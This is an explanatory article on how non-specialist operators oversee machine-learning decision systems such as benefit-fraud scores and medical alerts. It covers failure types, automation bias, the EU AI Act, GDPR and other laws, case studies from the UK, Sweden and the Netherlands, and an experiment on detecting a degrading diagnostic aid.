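# Human oversight of machine-learning decision systems by operators who are not AI specialists

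## The operator, the system and the ways it fails

Human oversight of a machine-learning decision system is the job of watching software that scores, ranks or decides cases, and stepping in to prevent or reduce harm when it goes wrong. The software learns its rules from records of past cases instead of people writing them all out. This makes it useful where the rules are hard to state, but also makes its mistakes hard to foresee.

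Most people who oversee machine-learning decision systems are not specialists in machine learning. A call screener on a child-protection line sees a risk score next to each incoming report. A nurse gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. A caseworker opens a benefit application that software has marked as suspicious. All three are operators, meaning that they work with the system or watch over it while it is in use. Each may know their field very well without being able to explain how the model produced its output.

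### From inputs to a decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a system of this kind on requests for advances, which are early payments for people waiting for their first Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system, describes how it works. In training, the model learns from past requests with known outcomes which characteristics of a claim were associated with fraud. In use, it takes data about a new request as its inputs and returns a score, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent.

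A score alone does not decide what happens to a request, so somebody has to choose a threshold. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, requests that score above it go to DWP staff for review. An employee looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. No outside company is involved, so DWP is both the provider (which supplies the system) and the deployer (which uses it). In many hospitals and companies, the provider and deployer are different organisations.

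If DWP lowers the threshold, the model catches more fraud, but more honest people wait for a check. No threshold can catch all the fraud without delaying any honest people, because some honest requests score higher than some fraudulent ones. Staffing also matters, because every referral takes up somebody's time.

DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. By its own figures, the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. DWP told members of parliament in a December 2025 letter that the direct result over three years was around 7,000 requests that the model marked as high-risk and staff then rejected. DWP is now extending the approach. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions.

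### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical office receives 10,000 applications a month. Its system flags 1,000 of them, and the office holds the payment on each until one of five operators confirms the flag or releases the money. The other 9,000 pass, normally without any operator looking at them.

| | Should be flagged | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
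| Passed | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The system sorts 9,200 of the 10,000 applications correctly, so its provider could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy, but seven in ten of its flags are wrong. It still does far better than chance. The 1,000 applications it flags include 300 of the 400 that need action, while 1,000 drawn at random would include about 40. Each operator gets 200 flags a month, roughly ten every working day, and ought to release 140 of them.

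Real systems have done about as badly. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims a DWP system flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group behind that finding, reports in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that in the pilot DWP had used to justify the system, two-thirds of high-risk cases had been receiving the wrong amount. A good pilot is weak evidence of how often flags will be right some years later.

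### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd does not count, and an organisation has to assign somebody the job and train them for it. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, also pairs monitoring with intervention, and lists overriding, suspending and disregarding an output as ways to intervene. In the example office, an operator monitors the system by checking a flagged application against its evidence. If the operator releases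 the payment, that is an override, a decision that replaces the system's output in one case.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of successful oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects wrong outputs and overrides them. At the highest, the person corrects only the wrong outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, so that person and system together do better than either would alone. The highest level is much harder to reach than it sounds, because every mistaken override worsens their joint performance.

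*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves the system's output, from one "on the loop", who monitors the process and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The example office could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop, although this would apply to only one application in ten.

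Gaube and colleagues also sort oversight into layers by what it acts on:

- Real-time oversight halts or changes single outputs before they do harm. The five operators do this.
- Systemic oversight follows the system over many cases and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how people work with it. An analyst who compares this month's flags with last year's does this.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer who orders retraining after a run of complaints does this.

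Researchers disagree on how broadly to define oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, exclude the monitoring of system performance, even when the same person does both. The EDPS, in its longer paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), concentrates on real-time oversight because it considers this the last chance for a person to stop an output from taking effect. The wider definition, which includes monitoring, is better for the example office because the system did not flag the 100 missed applications, so the five operators cannot find them by reviewing flags, however carefully.

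The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides it for one patient and reports the pattern to the people who maintain it. Sterz and colleagues see a danger in combining roles. A personnel manager whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates may be poorly suited to guarding against unfairness in the ranking used to select them.

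DWP, by contrast, has employees review cases and analysts monitor the model for errors. The employee who reviews an advance sees no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral, and DWP mixes in cases from a control group. This keeps the score from influencing the employee's judgment of the case, but it also means the employee cannot notice when the model goes wrong.

### What an operator needs

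An operator can sit in front of the system all day without overseeing it effectively. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight, and the operator has to meet all of them.

The first is causal power, which means that the person can change the system's behaviour or at least its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something. In the example office, a release button would be a pseudo-option if the month's payment run had already closed. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and what would reduce it. The person does not need complete knowledge or an understanding of how the model works inside. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that most people's minds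 would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An operator with a quota of closed cases may have the power, knowledge and alertness to release a wrongly held payment but still confirm the flag because that is quicker.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, if an office withholds the power or the knowledge from the operator, the operator is not responsible for the resulting harm, even if the job description includes that responsibility. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on what is at stake.

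Epistemic access is the condition that screens and training can improve most. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring down into whether the right information is available, whether the operator notices it, and whether the operator reads it correctly. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to act on. In the example office, a flag might rest on an out-of-date income record. If the screen leaves out the record's date, the information is not available, and taking more care will not help the operator. If the date sits in small type among forty other fields, it is available but easy to overlook. An operator may also see the date and think nothing of it, not realising that the applicant lost the job a week later. The first problem needs data, the second a better screen, and the third training or a clear standard.

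The same framework sets separate preconditions for intervention. The operator must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment, given its cost and the time it takes. Legal duties, especially in the EU, concern several of these preconditions.

### Six kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a single wrong output. For example, an applicant's income jumps in March because of a one-off holiday payment. Every record is correct, but the system flags the application because such jumps often go with undeclared work. The error can occur without a malfunction, since a model that deals in probabilities will get some cases wrong.

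Some failures start with a faulty input, meaning data that are false before they reach the model. The UK tax authority, HMRC, wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families because data falsely showed that they had emigrated. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), an account of a National Audit Office report, HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records because it was short of experienced staff. The auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026). The case does not depend on machine learning, since false data can do the same damage whatever software is used to make the decision.

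Drift is slower. The cases, the data or the outcomes change, and the model becomes less accurate. The example office's model may have learned from years when income from many small, irregular payments was rare and often went with undeclared work. As app-based delivery jobs spread, this pattern becomes common, but the model still scores it the same way and flags more and more honest people.

A system can also make more errors about some groups than about others. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the advances model, compares groups on how often the model marked a request as high-risk and how often a human decision-maker then found fraud. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, which DWP took as a sign that the model was tracking real risk. The model referred some other age groups more often but was right about them less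 often. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep it running in the meantime, partly because a person always makes the final decision. If that person decides well, an honest claimant will not be wrongly refused, but will still have to go through the extra check.

The fifth kind is use outside the intended scope. The office's model learned from new applications, but a manager short of staff switches it on for yearly renewals. The forms and the usual mistakes are different there, yet the system still produces scores as before. EDPS argues that warning operators about such limits is not enough, and that the system itself should have safeguards against running beyond its intended function.

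Last, the system may correctly carry out a goal or rule that is itself wrong. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst, as EDPS recounts. An outside advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and correcting one student's grade would have left the rule in place for everyone else.

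These kinds of failure overlap, and an operator cannot directly see which one has occurred. The operator sees only a mistaken flag or, when the system misses a case, nothing.

### Checking a machine that does the job better

Operators go wrong in two recognised ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on aviation and task monitoring that found both forms of this bias, and also points to evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even where it is more reliable than one's own judgment. The EDPS notes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

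The same operator could easily distrust the system's flags and overtrust its passes, although *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places distrust and overtrust at opposite ends of one spectrum. In the example office, an operator who released every flagged application unread would be right 70% of the time, and so would learn to distrust the flags. An operator who checked passed applications would have to read about ninety to find one that should have been flagged, and so would learn to trust the passes. Someone who dismissed the flags and accepted the passes would miss both the 300 applications that were correctly flagged and the 100 that were wrongly passed.

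Improving the system does not solve the problem, because people get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

The deeper difficulty is much older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants and flight decks where engineers had installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. She argued that to check the machine, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. If rules fully specify the decisions, a computer applies them faster and weighs more factors than a person can,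 so nobody can verify in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, there is no reason to prefer that judgment when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. Researchers still rely on her argument, and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) names the problem as a structural cause of failed oversight.

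How serious Bainbridge's problem is depends on what "better" means. The example office's system is better than any person at sorting 10,000 applications in a month. It is not better than a caseworker at settling one of them, because the caseworker can telephone the employer or ask for a payslip, and the model has only its inputs. The problem applies fully where the operator sees only those inputs. It is less serious where the operator can get evidence that the model never had, and an office has some control over whether the operator can do so.

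The example office has less excuse for relying on its operators to make up for a poor system. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its makers have dealt with the risks. The office relies on 700 releases a month to pay people whose applications have nothing wrong with them. It could answer that a flag is only a request for a closer look. That answer is reasonable if the look comes quickly, as with DWP's advances, where a referral that staff later approve adds a median of one day. It becomes weaker the longer the office holds the payment.

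## What the law requires operators to be able to see and do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what human oversight of high-risk systems must make possible. This legal category covers AI used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI built into some regulated products, including many medical devices. A system that helps decide who gets a public benefit would normally be high-risk. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign the oversight to people who are able to do it.

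In the Act, "operator" means a provider, a deployer or someone else in the supply chain, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The nurse or caseworker at the screen is a "natural person" to whom the deployer has assigned oversight.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists five things that these people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

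The first is to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation, partly to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. In the example office, understanding the limitations would mean knowing that seven in ten flags are wrong and that the model learned from new applications, not renewals. Detecting anomalies is harder. An operator who reviews ten flags a day may notice a strange one, but will probably not notice that the system has slowly begun to flag more delivery workers. The office would have to show its operators totals as well as individual cases, or assign that monitoring to someone else.

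The second requirement is to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five, because a provider could arguably satisfy it with a warning in the training material, and people who know about a bias can still have it. Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion, which may be the more likely error when most flags are wrong.

The third is to interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. An operator in the example office needs to know that, on the office's figures, a flag means "worth a look" rather than "probably wrong". If the Act applied in the UK, DWP's arrangement for advances would fit this requirement poorly, because the employee who reviews a request never sees the score. DWP would have to treat its analysts as the people who oversee the model.

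The fourth is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The wording covers passes as well as flags, but in practice the office's operators cannot reverse a pass they never see.

Last, operators must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". A factory robot is usually safe once it stops, but stopping a benefits system could leave 10,000 people waiting for money unless the office has a fallback.

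All five items concern what people are able to do, so the provider may still have complied if operators can override the system but confirm every flag anyway. A benefits decision doesn't need a second person, but for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing and border control.

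### What the provider discloses and the deployer arranges

Operators cannot understand a system's limitations if nobody tells them what they are. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* therefore requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover:

- the system's intended purpose, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks
- its tested level of accuracy, with the metrics used
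- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups and what input data it needs
- the oversight measures, and information that helps the deployer interpret the output
- maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

The item on accuracy allows a misleading answer, such as the 92% that the example office's provider could report. A provider that took seriously the duty to help deployers interpret the output would also report how often a flag is right. That figure would still come from the provider's test data, and the office's own applicants may differ from the cases in that data.

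The instructions go to the deployer, who must pass the relevant parts on to the operators. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

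Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum workload. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources, so the example office could give its five operators full authority but too many cases. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, warns deployers against treating the provider's documents as the complete answer, because the deployer controls how much time reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity.

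Providers and deployers have a separate duty concerning the AI literacy of staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Until 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of it. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26 contains a stronger requirement for competent people when a system is high-risk, but that requirement does not apply yet.

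### Dates and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, which would include the example office's system
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates, which could include a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device.

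FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a later deadline, August 2030, for high-risk systems that are intended for public authorities and already on the market before the rules start. If the example office already uses its system, its applicants could wait almost four more years for these protections.

In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council gave the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standard meant to cover human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is a draft that also covers logging and transparency. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to have complied. Without one, providers have to work out for themselves what it takes for a caseworker to "properly understand" a model. The EDPS's May 2026 checklist may help, but it is not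 a formal compliance test.

### Laws that depend on whether a person is involved

Data protection law already applies, and human involvement affects which decisions it restricts. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22. This gives organisations a reason to include a person in the process even if that person contributes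 very little.

Guidelines from European regulators require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The national court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

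SCHUFA makes what operators do in practice legally relevant. If the example office's operators release 700 of 1,000 flagged applications, the flag clearly does not determine the outcome. If they confirm nearly all of them, an applicant could argue that the software makes the decisions and the operators only sign them off. The judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another, so its effect on review within a single organisation is less certain.

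The example office may have a problem even if its operators review every flag well, because it holds the payment before anyone looks at the application. In October 2024 the Dutch authority advised on risk selection by the country's tax, benefits and customs services. According to the parliamentary record Tweede Kamer (2025), these services may select cases automatically without a specific legal basis if they use the selection only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. Any consequences for the person must come after meaningful human intervention, and further conditions apply. It would be safer for the office to hold the payment only after an operator has seen the flag.

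The same authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to explain what makes intervention meaningful in its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It asks whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, on what basis they may go against it, and whether they can disregard, complement or correct its data. For example, an algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the applicant's address is protected, while a person can find out why it is empty. The authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to consider such things. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance of July 2025 also covers manageable workloads and the monitoring of override rates.

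The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

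California's privacy regulator wrote the most concrete test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must follow them from January 2027 when they use such technology for significant decisions such as lending or hiring. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer meets three conditions on knowledge, review and authority. They bind only businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

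| Rule | What the person must know | What the person must review | What the person must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities and limitations, the risk of automation bias, how to interpret the output | The system's operation, including anomalies | Can "disregard, override or reverse the output", or stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the regulators' guidelines | Enough to be competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | The decision |
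| Dutch consultation draft | What the organisation expects, and on what basis to go against the algorithm | All relevant information, including what the algorithm lacks | The outcome and, where needed, the data |
| UK 2025 Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; involvement must be "meaningful" |
| California | How to "interpret and use" the output | The output and any other relevant information | Has "authority to make or change the decision" |

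California requires the reviewer to analyse the output and the other information, whereas Article 14 requires only that the person be able to do so. But California does not require that the reviewer have the power to stop the system, and its test does not address errors that show up only across many cases.

### Whether people can do what these laws expect

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules rest on an untested assumption that people can do the oversight expected of them. He surveyed 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 pieces of proposed or adopted legislation. He compared what these documents expect of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform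 any of the expected functions.

Green thinks this does harm beyond wasting the operators' time. If officials believe a person will catch the mistakes, they can approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. When the system harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the operator for missing the error. In the example office, a manager could defend a system whose flags are mostly wrong by pointing to the five operators, then blame one of them for a wrongly refused claim.

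He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Without enough evidence, the agency should not use the algorithm. The justification would then go through public review, and the agency could start only after approval. A system that violates fundamental rights would fail at the first step, whoever oversaw it. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide without human oversight, or to ban them altogether.

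Green's survey predates the final AI Act, and he defines oversight narrowly, as human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His evidence therefore raises more doubt about the five operators than about an analyst who studies a year of flags. Later research still leaves doubts about oversight of individual decisions. The EDPS's TechDispatch of September 2025 describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's.

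The TechDispatch, which offers no legal interpretation, accepts much of Green's diagnosis. It describes several flawed assumptions, including that operators have real authority and that oversight can make up for a defective system. But the EDPS draws a different conclusion, treating oversight as "one of several complementary measures" for protecting fundamental rights, alongside proper testing before use and continued improvement afterwards. It also recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer presume that the system is deciding by itself and set up oversight accordingly.

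Unreliable oversight is still worth having if it catches some errors and nobody has relaxed the other checks because of it. The AI Act broadly follows this approach, since a high-risk system must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management. Green's objection still mostly holds for Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK and California rules, where having a suitable reviewer removes restrictions or safeguards that would otherwise apply. An organisation benefits legally from having that reviewer whether or not the reviewer catches any errors.

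Green's demand for evidence is also compatible with the EDPS's position, but the AI Act only partly meets that demand. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system, and the assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight. The example office could write an accurate description in an afternoon, but Green would also want evidence, before the first payment was held, that its operators could tell the 300 correct flags from the 700 wrong ones.

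## Sorting failures by who could notice them

Before an office can test whether its operators catch errors, it has to know which errors reach them. The first step in designing oversight is therefore to go through the kinds of failure and ask who could notice each one.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies failures in AI systems and records how each one can be detected. Some set off an alert within minutes, and others take hours or days to discover. "Silent" failures are found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The scheme also matches each failure with the team that can fix it, so that not every failure is treated as a problem with the model.

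For human oversight, it is more useful to sort failures by whether they show in a single case, only across many cases, or only after the outcome is known. The outcome is what later turns out to be true, for example when tax records contradict the income an applicant declared. The example office can assign each failure to its operators, a monitoring team or the provider. The operators see single applications. The monitoring team, which could be one analyst, sees all 10,000 decisions a month and the outcomes as they come in. The provider knows the model's training data and intended use, and may see the same failure at other offices.

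| Failure | Example | Where it shows | Who has to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag | A one-off holiday payment looks like undeclared work | In the single case, if the operator can find out what the payment was | Operator |
| Wrong pass | The system misses an undeclared job | After the outcome is known, or if somebody checks passed applications | Monitoring team |
| One faulty input | An income record dates from before the applicant lost a job | In the single case, if the screen shows the date | Operator, who also reports it |
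| The same faulty input in many cases | A data feed stops updating | Across many cases | Monitoring team |
| Drift | Delivery work spreads, and honest people's income starts to look suspicious | Across many cases | Monitoring team, which asks the provider to retrain the model |
| More errors about one group | The system wrongly flags honest applicants born abroad more often than others | Across many cases, once outcomes are known | Monitoring team |
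| Use outside the intended scope | A manager switches the system on for renewals | In the single case, but only to someone who knows the limits | Provider, which should block such use |
| Wrong goal or rule | The model learned which applications staff used to stop, not which ones were wrong | After the outcome is known | Provider, with the office's managers |

Operators can catch a wrong output when they have evidence that the model lacks, as child-protection call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did with some miscalculated risk scores in the late 2010s. Faulty inputs appear twice in the table because an operator who sees an old income figure in an application cannot tell whether one record is old or the feed is broken. Correcting the figure fixes that application but not a broken feed, so the operator's job has to include reporting the problem.

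Somebody also has to receive the reports. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income that determines people's sickness and parental benefits. Many applicants confirm outdated details, and the agency makes only limited checks. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026), this leads to underpayment in around 40,000 cases a year. That is fewer than one decision in 200, so staff could take each underpayment for an isolated mistake. The auditors found it unclear which department had overall responsibility for monitoring these decisions. Like HMRC's child benefit errors, the problem does not depend on machine learning.

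Having two owners can be as bad as having none, because responsibility may become diffuse. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their oversight framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. The example office would do better to put one name against each row, even where several people have to act.

The provider is responsible for the goal because it chose what the model would learn to predict. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2019 audit of software that chose patients for extra care in the United States. The software's developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. It predicted spending accurately, and a nurse looking at one patient's score would have noticed nothing odd. In a simulation, using a direct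 measure of illness raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Patterns that no single file reveals

Drift is hard for operators to notice even when it does real damage. Suppose the spread of delivery work adds 70 wrong flags a month in the example office. Each operator would get 214 flags instead of 200 and should release 72% of them instead of 70%, a difference nobody would notice while working through them. An analyst who compared the two months could see 70 more held payments, most of them to people with many small sources of income.

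Unequal treatment can be even harder to notice, because the flags may look fine. For years the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to flag claims from parents who had stayed at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses investigations from 2017, covering 5,082 cases selected by the model and 1,047 drawn at random by the agency. The model's flags were right 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one. An investigator who handled only flagged cases would have had no reason to suspect unfairness towards people with a foreign background. Yet among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish one.

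Both figures can be true because the model flagged people with a foreign background far more often overall. Discovering this requires knowing how many people in each group made no mistake, which the random sample showed. The agency replied that being wrongly selected more often was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But investigators of flagged cases could not have seen this problem, however good their decisions were. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the model in 2025, during an inspection by the data protection authority. The agency said it stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the AI Act.

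To judge whether a difference between groups is unfair, a monitoring team needs a standard and enough cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could signal unfairness under the provider's own standard, but the overseer or a supervisor often has to make that judgment. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would remove the gap.

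It also needs something to compare the system with. In a 2023 pilot, Amsterdam let a model screen all incoming welfare applications. The city had adjusted the model because an earlier version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that in the pilot the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals. Because the model had replaced the old screening, the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. It shelved the model that November.

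### The applications nobody opens

If all five operators in the example office did perfect work for a month, they would confirm 300 flags and release 700 payments. They would never see the 100 applications that the system wrongly passed, and their records would show no mistakes.

The records could even improve as the problem grew. Suppose the provider raises the threshold, and the system now flags only 600 applications, 240 of them correctly. The operators have much less work, and they find four in ten flags correct instead of three in ten. But the number of wrongly passed applications, which they can't see, has risen from 100 to 160.

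An office can find wrong passes by waiting for outcomes or by checking a sample of passed applications. In breast screening, researchers can count wrong passes more fully because radiologists normally read every mammogram. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) examines a "rule-out" system, which would pass low-risk mammograms without a human reading. The system would have passed 223 cancers, but radiologists had also missed 82 of these, so it would have missed 141 that radiologists had caught, or about one for every 600 cases passed. It would also have left radiologists 66 cancers that they had originally missed, and they might find some of these if they had fewer images to read. Similarly, a caseworker would also have missed some of the example office's 100 wrong passes, so the system did not add all 100.

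A failure can go unnoticed even when outcomes are known, if nobody compares them with what the system did. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts a 2021 evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospital staff often learn which patients had sepsis, but, as Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how the model performs across a population.

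### Forty heart sounds

People who handle cases one by one might still sense that a system is getting worse, at least if it gets much worse quickly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system.

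The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that its reliability fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before a system's output can influence them. Their first answers also showed how well these participants did unaided.

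Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy showed no significant decline, so harder recordings do not explain the drop. Person and AI together never did better than the stronger of the two alone. In the first block, participants with the AI did worse than the AI alone would have done. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants.

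Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who did so finished with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Half of the recordings were abnormal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The 52% is especially discouraging because these participants had first given more accurate answers and then changed them.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

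Schlicker and colleagues think the explanation may lie in how participants judged themselves. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third block, although the answers were no worse. Trust in the AI fell more slowly. With the 96% figure in mind, participants may have taken disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and it rests on exploratory comparisons in a small sample.

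The design has other limits. Everyone met the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or other order effects may have influenced the results. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, so the results don't show which mattered more. Participants had no patient to examine and little other clinical information. A doctor on a ward has more chances to notice a contradiction, but also more distractions. A real system would probably deteriorate more slowly or unevenly.

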